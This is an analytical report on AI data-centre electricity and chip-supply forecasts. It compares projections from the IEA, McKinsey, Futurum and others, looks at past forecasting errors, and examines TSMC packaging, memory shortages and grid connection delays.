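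Forecasts vary more for 2035. The IEA's 2025 report gave about 700 TWh if AI adoption disappoints and supply stays tight, about 1,200 TWh in the base case, and just over 1,700 TWh if adoption is strong and supply chains keep up. In November 2026, BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* forecast 2,354 TWh, or 7% of world electricity demand, which is well above the IEA's highest case.

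### Forecasts of the chip market

Chip-market forecasts give annual sales in dollars, so they correspond to the capacity added each year rather than the total in use. They also differ from one another in which chips they include.

*The Age of Agentic Silicon* (2026), by the technology research firm Futurum, forecasts revenue from all data-centre semiconductors, including memory and ordinary processors. In its base case, revenue rises from $241 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030. GPUs and custom AI chips account for about $840 billion of the 2030 total. Futurum's growth rates for each imply that together they brought in about $195 billion in 2025, so their combined revenue would grow 34% a year.

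Dell'Oro's forecast for 2030 is $1.8 trillion, but it also includes network cards and storage drives (Lagonsin, 2026, *Dell'Oro lifts data centre chip forecast on AI demand*). At the low end, the research firm Omdia forecast in August 2025 that sales of AI processors would reach $286 billion in 2030.

| Forecast | Quantity | Start | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2025 | Electricity, all data centres | 415 TWh (2024) | 945 TWh | 15% |
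| IEA, 2026 | Electricity, all data centres | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh | 14% |
| Gartner, June 2026 | Electricity, all data centres | 447 TWh (2025) | over 1,200 TWh | 22% |
| Gartner, June 2026 | Capacity, all data centres | 104 GW (2025) | 290 GW | 23% |
| McKinsey, April 2025 | Capacity demand, all data centres | 82 GW (2025) | 219 GW | 22% |
| McKinsey, April 2025 | Capacity demand, AI only | 44 GW (2025) | 156 GW | 29% |
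| Futurum, July 2026 | Revenue, all data-centre chips | $241 billion (2025) | $1,213 billion | 38% |
| Omdia, August 2025 | Revenue, AI processors | $207 billion (2025) | $286 billion | 7% |

Futurum's base case has revenue growing by an average of 38% a year, with the fastest growth in the first two years. Revenue more than doubles in 2026 and rises another 54% in 2027, to at least $742 billion, leaving growth of no more than 18% a year from 2028 to 2030. The bear case for 2030 is $747 billion, roughly the level the base case reaches in 2027, and the bull case is $2.2 trillion.

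### What the forecasters build their models from

The IEA works mainly from industry projections of server shipments. In simplified form, a model of this kind calculates

electricity used = servers in use × average power per server × hours × PUE (for cooling and other overheads)

Each year the modeller adds the new servers and removes the old ones. The advantage is that a forecast cannot run far ahead of the number of servers that suppliers can deliver. But suppliers can see only a few years ahead. Huang and colleagues note that the shipment projections behind the IEA's base case run to 2028, and the last two years of the forecast extend that trajectory. A shipment model's forecast will be too low if factories expand faster than their owners planned.

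Other forecasters count announced projects, and their forecasts can jump. In December 2025 BloombergNEF, for example, expected American data centres to need 106 GW by 2035, 36% more than it had forecast in April. Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* attributes the increase mainly to new early-stage projects. These are the most likely to shrink, be delayed or be cancelled, and developers may propose the same one in several places. A count can therefore overstate how much capacity the listed projects will add. It can also be too low for later years, because few companies have yet announced what they will open in the 2030s. Even after the increase, Axios' *the data center boom upwardly revised* (2025) described BloombergNEF's outlook as conservative compared with those of Goldman Sachs, BCG and McKinsey.

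A third approach starts from the work that computers will do. The modeller assumes how many people and companies will use AI, how much computation each task takes and how efficiently chips perform it, then calculates the capacity required. McKinsey's split between AI and other workloads fits this approach, as does Futurum's division of chip revenue between training and inference. Only this approach can account for a new use before anyone orders chips for it, but its inputs are very uncertain. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while agents, video and reasoning can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres now use. Kauf concludes that the projected growth depends on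 the spread of newer uses such as agents. A small error in the assumed speed of adoption could therefore change the forecast severalfold.

The forecasts are not fully independent of one another. McKinsey's listed sources include Nvidia's investor presentations and reports by Gartner and IDC, another market research firm. McKinsey and Gartner forecast nearly the same growth rate, but because McKinsey used Gartner's reports, this agreement is only weak confirmation of either forecast.

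The forecasts also differ in whether they allow for shortages. McKinsey labels its figures as demand, and Gartner warns that the grid will not supply enough power for the data centres companies want to build. The IEA lowers its near-term forecast to account for such shortages. Part of the gap between 950 and 1,200 TWh may be demand that the IEA expects to go unmet.

### How 29% growth in power can mean a slowdown in compute

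Growth rates of 15–23% a year cover all data centres, including conventional computing, which is growing more slowly. In McKinsey's scenario, AI capacity alone grows 29% a year. The IEA's rate for accelerated servers is almost the same, at 30%.

Compute grows faster than power because each new generation of chips does more computation per watt. If the average chip in use becomes 40% more efficient each year, 29% annual growth in power means compute grows by a factor of 1.8 a year (1.29 × 1.4). If efficiency improves by 50% a year, the factor is 1.9.

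Those efficiency figures are on the high side, since Epoch AI's data give a range of 25% to 43%. At 25%, compute would grow by a factor of only 1.6 a year.

When growth is slowing, the average chip in use also improves more slowly than the newest one, because old chips make up more of the total. In McKinsey's scenario, the AI capacity added each year rises from 13 GW in 2025 to 31 GW in 2030. Suppose that new chips become 40% more efficient each year, and that the chips already installed in 2025 were on average three-quarters as efficient as new ones, in line with Epoch AI's figures. If operators retire nothing, compute grows about 13-fold in five years, or 1.66 times a year. Chips from 2025 and earlier would still use more than a quarter of the power in 2030 while doing only 8% of the computing, so operators would have good reason to replace them. Replacing them all with 2030 models would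 raise growth to 1.8 times a year. With annual efficiency gains of 50%, compute would grow 1.75 times a year without replacement and 1.9 times with it. A fair range for the growth the scenario implies is therefore 1.7 to 1.9 times a year.

The current 2.5 is growth in annual sales, so it is most comparable to growth in the capacity added each year. In McKinsey's forecast, these additions grow 19% a year, and 1.19 × 1.4 is again about 1.67. McKinsey's starting point for additions is also realistic. Epoch AI's estimates imply sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which need roughly 11 GW of IT power, or 13–15 GW with cooling and other overheads.

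| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time | Increase over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (AI chip sales since 2024) | 9 months | 98-fold |
| 1.9 times | 13 months | 25-fold |
| 1.8 times | 14 months | 19-fold |
| 1.67 times | 16 months | 13-fold |

If chips improve by 40% a year, the industry would have to add 79% more power each year than the year before to keep compute sales growing 2.5 times a year. Starting from the 13 GW added in 2025, it would add about 236 GW in 2030 alone. That is more than the total data-centre capacity McKinsey forecasts for that year, and none of the forecasts above comes near it.

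The dollar forecasts imply a similar slowdown. If AI chip revenue grows 34% a year, as in Futurum's base case, and a dollar continues to buy 45% more compute each year, compute sales would grow 1.9-fold a year. Futurum's bull case gives about 2.3-fold. With the same yearly gain in compute per dollar, the base-case forecast for revenue from all data-centre chips implies that compute sales would nearly triple in 2026, grow 2.2-fold in 2027 and then only 1.7-fold a year. The real increase in 2026 is probably smaller, because higher memory prices raise revenue without adding compute.

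The same forecast can alarm a grid planner and mean a slowdown to someone who forecasts AI progress. In the IEA's base case, data centres' electricity use grows more than four times as fast as that of all other sectors. But compute sales have been multiplying by 2.5 every year, which would amount to a 98-fold increase over five years, and the IEA's projection implies an increase of only 13-fold to 25-fold. Computing would keep growing even if electricity use stayed flat, as long as operators kept replacing old chips with better ones. In the IEA's most pessimistic case, electricity use levels off but the amount of computing continues to rise.

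### Forecasts that were too high

The best-known failed forecast appeared in *Dig more coal — the PCs are coming*, which the analysts Peter Huber and Mark Mills published in *Forbes* in 1999. They claimed that the internet already used 8% of American electricity and that all computing used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half of the grid would power the digital economy within a decade.

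Huber and Mills's main error was in estimating how much electricity the internet was already using. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the calculation and found that it overstated this use by about a factor of eight. Huber and Mills had assumed, for example, that a personal computer and its peripherals drew about 1,000 watts, when a typical desktop machine and monitor drew less than 200. They then projected fast growth from this inflated base, which made the result still worse. In 2023, almost 25 years later, data centres used 4.4% of American electricity, according to figures cited by Huang and colleagues.

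Later forecasters had better measurements but underestimated efficiency gains. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that on current trends American data centres would use more than 100 TWh in 2011, up from about 61 TWh in 2006. Berkeley Lab later estimated that they used only about 70 TWh in 2014.

Eric Masanet and colleagues, in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), showed that the same thing had happened worldwide. They estimated that data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%, while their workloads rose 6.5-fold. Workloads grew about 26% a year, but the work done per unit of electricity rose about 25% a year, which almost cancelled out the growth. A forecast that assumed electricity use would grow in line with workloads would have been several times too high.

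Some of those savings were available only once. Software that let one server do the work of several machines raised utilisation from very low levels. Companies also moved their computing from small server rooms to hyperscale data centres. The IEA estimates that cooling takes over 30% of the electricity in a less efficient company data centre, but only about 7% in an efficient hyperscale one. AI developers already use efficient hyperscale sites, so they have little left to save on cooling.

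The decade of flat electricity use is a poor precedent for AI. Use stayed level because efficiency improved as fast as computing grew. AI chips' efficiency is improving by about 40% a year, faster than that of servers in the 2010s, but AI compute sales are growing by 150% a year.

### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters who extended the flat trend soon made the opposite mistake and underestimated demand. In 2016 Berkeley Lab projected that American data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020. They had already used 76 TWh in 2018, and consumption then grew 18% a year to reach 176 TWh in 2023, according to Huang and colleagues. The IEA estimates that worldwide consumption grew 12% a year in the five years to 2024. The easy efficiency gains were running out just as companies began to install large numbers of power-hungry AI servers.

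Chip forecasters made larger errors in less time. In 2024 Omdia expected the market for AI data-centre chips to grow from $78 billion that year to $151 billion in 2029, according to EP&T Magazine's *AI data centre chip demand to reach $151B in 2029*. A year later Omdia had raised its 2024 figure by 58%, to $123 billion, and expected sales of $207 billion in 2025, which would exceed the 2029 forecast four years early. A change in what Omdia counts may explain some of the miss, but not most of it.

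Omdia gave reasonable arguments for expecting growth to slow. Its analyst Alexander Harrowell argued that the largest AI models had not grown since January 2021 and that developers were turning to a variety of smaller ones. Models of similar size were also becoming more efficient. Omdia believed that companies still equipping themselves with AI chips were driving sales, and that once they had finished, from about 2026, growth would depend on demand for AI applications.

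The applications needed far more computing than that argument allowed for. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and agents may work on one task for hours. Developers used the efficiency gains for these more demanding uses instead of buying fewer chips. Harrowell had noted part of this effect in 2024, saying that cheaper models would bring in more users, which would tend to offset the lost demand.

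In the 2025 edition, Omdia again cited smaller models and better efficiency as reasons for slow growth, and forecast that the market would grow only 7% a year from 2025 to reach $286 billion in 2030. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia alone had data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, or about $430 billion a year. Subtracting a fifth to allow for networking would still leave Nvidia well above Omdia's 2030 forecast for the entire market. By August 2026, Omdia expected revenue for the whole semiconductor industry to grow 94.1% that year, according to Yicai's *Omdia：AI需求激增，2026年半导体市场增幅上调至94.1%* (2026). Rising memory prices probably account for a good part of that growth, since memory makes up more than half of the revenue Omdia expects.

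Other forecasters have also raised their estimates recently. BloombergNEF now expects data centres to use about twice as much electricity in 2035 as the 1,200 TWh it once forecast. Wang (2026) reports in *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030* that AMD, which sells server processors and so has an interest in a high estimate, raised its forecast of the 2030 market for them from over $120 billion to about $220 billion in three months. Futurum's forecast for data-centre processors in 2030, published a month earlier, was $110 billion.

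A forecaster who uses all the available information should revise down about as often as up, so a run of increases suggests that forecasters have been slow to accept the pace of growth. It does not prove that the earlier forecasts were wrong, since 2030 and 2035 have yet to arrive. The evidence is also weaker than the number of revisions implies, because they all come from the same boom. Forecasters who extrapolated the internet's growth in the late 1990s were badly wrong.

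Data centres' electricity use grew 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection. But one year is a short test, especially for a model built on server shipments, because suppliers already knew much of what they would deliver that year.

Growth in AI-focused data centres is the part of the forecast still to be tested. The IEA says their electricity consumption rose 50% in 2025, but its forecast that consumption will triple by 2030 requires average growth of only 25% a year. If growth stayed at 50%, they would use about 1,300 TWh in 2030, and all data centres together would use over 1,700 TWh instead of the forecast 950. The IEA expects a lower figure mainly because it thinks suppliers will be unable to deliver enough chips, memory, turbines and grid connections. It also says consumption could exceed its forecast after 2030 as those suppliers expand.

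## Can chip and memory factories supply the growth?

Chip factories have expanded quickly so far. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, nearly doubled its capacity to package AI chips in 2025 and was on course to do so again in 2026. Its plans would let compute sales more than double in 2027, if memory makers keep up, and grow more slowly in 2028.

### From wafer to server

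An accelerator starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines built by the Dutch company ASML print circuit patterns on the wafer with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows very fine detail. TSMC then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. It labels its manufacturing processes 5nm, 3nm and 2nm, from older to newer.

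Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic. The world supply of 3nm to 5nm wafers for chips shipped in 2025 was 3.2–3.5 million. The AI chip designers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of them, and most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM supply for 2025's chips was worth $31.6 billion, and that the four designers took more than 90% of it.

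Packaging joins the logic to the memory. TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). CoWoS supply for 2025 was about 600,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimated the four designers' share at over 90% in March 2026, but at 80–85% in its May update, after TSMC's expansion.

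TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. Manufacturers then build the chips into servers and racks. Futurum Group listed technical difficulties and slow ramp-up in assembly among the constraints of 2025, but companies can add assembly lines more easily than chip factories because assembly needs no lithography machines.

### What suppliers plan for 2027 and 2028

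TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the figures come from equipment suppliers and analysts. Epoch AI uses estimates of 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The original target for the end of 2026 was 110,000, but TSMC is now set to pass 130,000, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which relays the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES.

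TSMC plans to produce at least 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, and optimists expect 240,000–260,000 by the end of that year. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) gives a slower schedule, with 260,000 by 2028. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). TSMC had not divided its orders among equipment makers by July 2026, which raised fears of late deliveries.

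A logic factory, or fab, takes longer. In October 2026 TSMC announced an additional 3nm fab in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. That is probably close to the minimum, because TSMC is expanding a site it already runs. 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October earnings call, lists three other new 3nm fabs, with one due in Tainan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of that year, and one in Japan in 2028. TSMC also expects its 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

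TSMC is adding some logic capacity more quickly by converting 5nm equipment to make 3nm chips, and Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* quotes the company as saying it also shares capacity between its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. TSMC raised its capital expenditure for 2026 to $60–64 billion, above the $53.6 billion analysts had expected, to speed up work on 2nm and packaging (S&P Global (2026)).

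The outlook for memory is less clear. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. Memory makers need cleanrooms and some of the same equipment as TSMC, so a new memory plant probably takes at least as long to build as a new logic fab.

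| Stage | Supply for 2025's chips | Share used by four AI chip designers | Expansion | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% | four new 3nm fabs in 2027–2028; 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027 | 15–20 months or more for a fab |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | over 90% | shortage expected through 2027 | probably similar to logic |
| CoWoS packaging | about 600,000 wafers | 80–90% | from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028 | at least 7–9 months for equipment |

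Packaging capacity gives a rough limit on how fast compute sales can grow. If capacity rose steadily between year-ends, it averaged about 26,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 54,000 in 2025, a 2.1-fold increase. Compute sales grew 2.7-fold, so each wafer carried about 30% more compute. The table below assumes the same improvement every year.

| Year | Average CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Growth in capacity | Implied growth in compute |
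|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100,000 | 1.9 times | 2.4 times |
| 2027 | 165,000–190,000 | 1.65–1.9 times | 2.1–2.5 times |
| 2028 | 230,000–255,000 | 1.3–1.4 times | 1.7–1.8 times |

The result for 2026 is close to the recent trend of 2.5 times a year. The figure for 2028 falls within the 1.7 to 1.9 that McKinsey's power forecast implies, but it could easily be too low because TSMC has exceeded its packaging plans before and still has time to order more equipment for 2028. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) also describes outside packaging firms expanding and Intel competing with its own packaging technology.

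### What memory's share of cost measures

When Epoch AI says memory makes up nearly two-thirds of AI chip costs, it means the cost of components, which are memory, logic dies, packaging and auxiliary parts such as substrates. Across the four designers' chips, memory's share of that total rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. The 63% figure could be anywhere from 60% to 67% if only the cost of memory is uncertain, and from 54% to 73% if the errors in all the component costs push the share the same way.

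The 63% excludes the designer's profit margin and the rest of the server, so memory's share of the price is much lower. Nvidia's production costs are about a quarter of its revenue. Even if chip components accounted for all of those costs, memory would be about 16% of what Nvidia's customers pay. The share is higher for Google, which uses its own chips and doesn't pay Nvidia's margin.

Memory's share of component spending rose partly because designers put more memory in each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI finds that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, faster than their computing power. Spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

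The HBM market grew more slowly than AI chip sales in 2025. Micron's estimates of its value, which Epoch AI uses, rose from $18 billion to $35 billion, or 1.9 times, while compute sales rose 2.7 times. The comparison is loose, because prices and the amount of memory per chip also changed. But American designers could also draw on supply that had previously gone to China, which took an estimated 7 million stacks from Samsung in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls closed off that market. By the second half of 2025 the four designers were using nearly all the HBM in the world, so they cannot gain much more by taking other buyers' share.

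Memory makers can still switch production from ordinary memory to HBM, which leaves less memory for phones and PCs. Deloitte calls the competition for wafers and packaging "zero-sum" and cites a projection that memory shortages would push prices up 50% by mid-2026. Longport reports that the investment bank Macquarie forecast an 11.6% fall in smartphone sales in 2026. Falling phone sales also free some advanced logic capacity for AI chip designers, though not necessarily on the manufacturing process they need.

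### Which stage limits production in late 2026?

Supply is tight at every stage. Chen (2026) reported in September that TSMC's 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS capacity were all in short supply (*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*), and TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% price rise for CoWoS (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). But a shortage at one stage limits total output only if more supply at that stage alone would produce more finished chips.

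By that standard, memory is the most likely limit. AI already takes nearly all HBM, the makers have sold out, and customers are offering to pay for factories. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but it is now expanding fast, and extra packaging capacity is of little use without memory to package. The main weakness in this argument is that Epoch AI's outlook for memory dates from May.

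The supply of advanced logic wafers is also close to limiting growth. In 2024 and 2025, AI designers could get more wafers by outbidding makers of other products, so Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint in those years. Outbidding works only while AI's share is small. If compute sales are to grow 2.5 times a year and each wafer provides 30% more compute each year, AI's wafer use must grow 1.9 times a year. AI used 12% of supply in 2025, so at that rate it would need about 43% of 2025's total output in 2027 and over 80% in 2028. TSMC is building new fabs, but AI demand is also concentrating on the 3nm process, which Google's TPUv7 uses and Nvidia's Rubin is moving to.

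TSMC has long said that its own output is the limit. In January 2026 its managers said that wafer supply, not electricity, was the main bottleneck for AI, because the big cloud companies had planned their power five or six years earlier (StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). By October it had sent teams to inspect power supplies and data-centre construction in the United States, and said that demand still exceeded supply. TSMC's view is therefore based on more than its customers' orders, though it has an interest in reassuring investors about demand.

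Accounts of the October call differ on whether the shortage will worsen, but neither suggests that it is about to end. In the Korean report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, 박 (2026) writes that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. In *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 郑 (2026) reports that the chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

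Chinese factories are unlikely to ease the limits on supply. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Export controls restrict its main ways of expanding production, and without foreign memory its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Even if Huawei made twice as much as Epoch AI expects in 2026, it would add less to world supply than a few weeks of Nvidia's growth.

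### How large an increase can suppliers absorb?

One way to judge whether an increase in demand is large is to compare it with how much more suppliers can deliver. They can use spare capacity, draw on stocks, divert output from other products and bring forward any expansion that fits within their lead time. By this measure, the increase is large if it exceeds all of these combined, because buyers then face a shortage until new factories open.

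Whether factories can supply the growth depends on the stage of production. TSMC says its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, so a 20% rise in demand for all kinds of chips would be large by comparison. Capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, grew by more than 80% in 2025, so a 20% rise in demand for packaging would have been easy to meet.

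The consultancy Bain (2024) warned that a chip shortage was highly likely if demand across the semiconductor supply chain as a whole rose by about 20% or more. It expected the increase to come from data centres together with a wave of new AI-enabled PCs and phones. If PC sales grew 31% and phone sales 15% between 2023 and 2026, it calculated, the most advanced fabs would have to raise output by 25–35%. That would take four or five extra fabs, at a cost of $40–75 billion.

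Bain also estimated that if data-centre demand for current GPUs doubled by 2026, suppliers of some key components would have to increase output by 30% or more, and CoWoS capacity would have to almost triple. It named HBM and packaging among the largest supply risks.

The shortage came where Bain had said it would. CoWoS packaging capacity grew about ninefold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, and roughly tripled in the last two of those years, but packaging was still scarce because AI demand had far more than doubled. Bain was less accurate about the cause. AI data centres created the shortage largely by themselves, and the resulting memory prices hurt the phone market, which Bain had thought might boom.

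These events provide little evidence about whether 20% is the right threshold, because demand for AI chips grew so much faster than 20% that a threshold of 10% or 50% would also have predicted a shortage. Bain's figure works best as a rule of thumb for the whole industry. It is a poor guide to specialised stages such as packaging, where suppliers have grown much faster.

### Checking power forecasts against chip output

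Every AI data centre in a power forecast needs chips, so comparing the forecast with world chip output can show whether it is possible. The consulting firm London Economics International (LEI) tried this comparison in *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025). The Southern Environmental Law Center, which commissioned the work, has voiced concerns about data centres' environmental impact, according to the American Public Power Association.

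LEI added up data-centre forecasts from US utilities, grid operators and planning agencies that cover 77% of the country's power system, using the low end wherever a forecast gave a range. The forecast growth in demand from 2025 to 2030 totalled 57 GW. LEI then assumed that each new AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, would need about 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 watts in 2030. On that assumption, the growth would require an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.

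To estimate supply, LEI started with the 3.85 million data-centre GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023. It assumed growth of 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year until 2028 and 7.6% a year after that. World output would reach 7.9 million chips in 2030, and six years of production could support 63 GW of new demand. American data centres would therefore need 90% of the world's new AI chips, which LEI called unrealistic because the United States accounted for less than half of world chip demand.

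The method is sound, but LEI's supply estimate was much too low. It used growth rates for the whole semiconductor industry, but AI chips used only a small part of advanced wafers in 2023 and could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. LEI assumed output would rise 32% in two years, while CoWoS capacity rose nearly fivefold. The starting figure also left out Google's and Amazon's chips. LEI's growth rates imply an average of 1.4 million chips per quarter from all makers in 2026, and Broadcom's 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter were more than half of that.

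LEI's other assumptions made the shortfall look larger. A recent Nvidia chip accounts for about 2,400 watts at a hyperscaler's site, so 57 GW would take about 24 million chips over six years instead of LEI's 35 million. The United States also receives more of the supply than LEI thought. Epoch AI finds from customs records that 72% of AI compute has ended up there since 2022. LEI relied partly on Nvidia's sales by customer location, which probably miss many chips that reach American data centres through server makers in Asia.

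The chips sold in 2025 need about 14 GW, including cooling and other overheads. If annual sales stayed at that level, six years of sales would supply enough chips for 84 GW. LEI's 57 GW would take 68% of those chips, slightly below the share the United States already receives. Scaling the forecasts up to the whole country raises the requirement to about 74 GW, or 88% of the chips, which would be hard to meet without growth, but sales have already grown well beyond the 2025 level.

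No one seems to have published a detailed reply to LEI's calculation. CIO Dive reported that, on the day the calculation appeared, the US Department of Energy published an estimate that the country would need 100 GW of new peak capacity by 2030, half of it for data centres, which is close to LEI's 57 GW. LEI's other main argument, that developers request power for the same project in several places, does not depend on chip supply and may still be right.

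The same check works better with packaging data. About 600,000 CoWoS wafers went into chips that need 14 GW, which is roughly 23 kilowatts per wafer. That ratio should change slowly, since LEI found that the power AI chips draw per square millimetre of silicon had risen only about 3% a year. In McKinsey's scenario, AI data centres add 31 GW in 2030, which would require about 110,000 wafers a month, less than TSMC's expected capacity at the end of 2026. So if McKinsey is right, something other than packaging will limit growth. If compute sales instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the 236 GW needed in 2030 would require about 860,000 wafers a month, more than three times what TSMC plans for 2028.

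## Can the power be found, and is the added load large for the grid?

The United States can probably supply enough electricity for the AI chips made in the next few years, but some of it will arrive late or cost more than grid power does now. Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity but account for a much larger share of the growth in American demand. The load forecast for Texas is large even by the standards of the post-war decades.

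### Why a finished data centre may have no power

Developers can build a data centre in one to two years, but its power supply often takes longer. Connecting to the grid can take five to ten years in many places. The IEA gives average waits of two to three years for transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, and about five years for gas turbines. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts the wait for turbines at five to seven years.

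Grid connections are slow partly because the grid operator has to check that the new load won't overload anything. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes the usual steps. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the project added, then estimates the cost of any upgrades. If the developer accepts that cost, engineers design the physical connection and estimate its cost. The utility starts work on the upgrades only after the developer signs an agreement. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34 months. When a project drops out, the operator may have to repeat the studies for other projects that relied on its upgrades.

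These delays affect power plants as well as data centres. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* estimates that projected demand would also require about 8,000 km of new high-voltage transmission lines a year, roughly ten times the current pace.

Local opposition can stop a project. The IEA cites a count in which opponents or officials blocked or delayed 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict construction, across 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against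 Data Centers* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

After the elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). American developers complete less than 10 GW a year, and most of the planned capacity was unlikely to open soon anyway. A developer turned away by one town can also try another. The votes will probably affect where companies build, and sites due late in the decade, more than what opens in 2027.

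*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft lowered its capital expenditure guidance for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries". At $38 billion per gigawatt, the $5 billion reduction would pay for only about 0.13 GW of complete data centre. Microsoft's phrase does not show that a lack of power caused the delay. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) finds that local opposition and shortages of skilled labour and equipment threaten even projects backed by big technology companies.

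### Why connection requests overstate what companies will build

In December 2024, large users were asking to connect 63 GW of new load to the main Texas grid, about three-quarters of it for data centres. The total had reached 130 GW by April 2025 and was over 230 GW by January 2026. The IEA compares this with the state's record peak demand of 85 GW. Britain's 140 proposed data centres could together require 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

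Developers have good reason to ask for more than they need. American queues are mostly first come, first served, and joining one has cost very little. A developer can apply before it has a customer, or request connections for the same project in several places and keep the best offer. Longer waits make it more valuable to apply early, and the resulting speculative requests lengthen the waits further. Works in Progress reports that applicants withdrew 72% of the requests submitted since 2000.

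Even a data centre that opens will use less power than it requested. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, found that the hyperscale sites it examined averaged 75% of their grid-connected capacity over a year. Smaller sites that rent space to several companies averaged 57%. So if a developer requests 1 GW in each of four places and builds a hyperscale site in only one, the queue shows 4 GW but the average load will be about 0.75 GW.

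Cutting every queue by 72% would be a mistake, though, because that figure seems to come mainly from power plants. A hyperscaler with chips on order is less likely to withdraw than a small solar developer. Grid operators are also raising deposits and asking for proof that applicants control their land, which should make future requests more reliable. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* treats estimates based on project pipelines as a noisy signal of where developers want the grid to expand. Measured consumption is better evidence of how much power data centres use.

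### Generating power on site

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants. When xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Ostrovsky notes that the company brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. The company scaled back the turbines when it later got a 150 MW grid connection.

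Replacing the grid permanently is harder, because data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A gas turbine is available only 85–95% of the time. Suppose a 1 GW site has ten 100 MW turbines that fail independently and are each available 90% of the time. All ten will be available only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 15 turbines, the site would still be short of full power for about 20 hours a year, and with 16 for about four hours. The IEA estimates that on-site plants need 30–70% more capacity than the load they serve. Extra turbines don't help if the gas pipeline fails, so a site may also need stored fuel.

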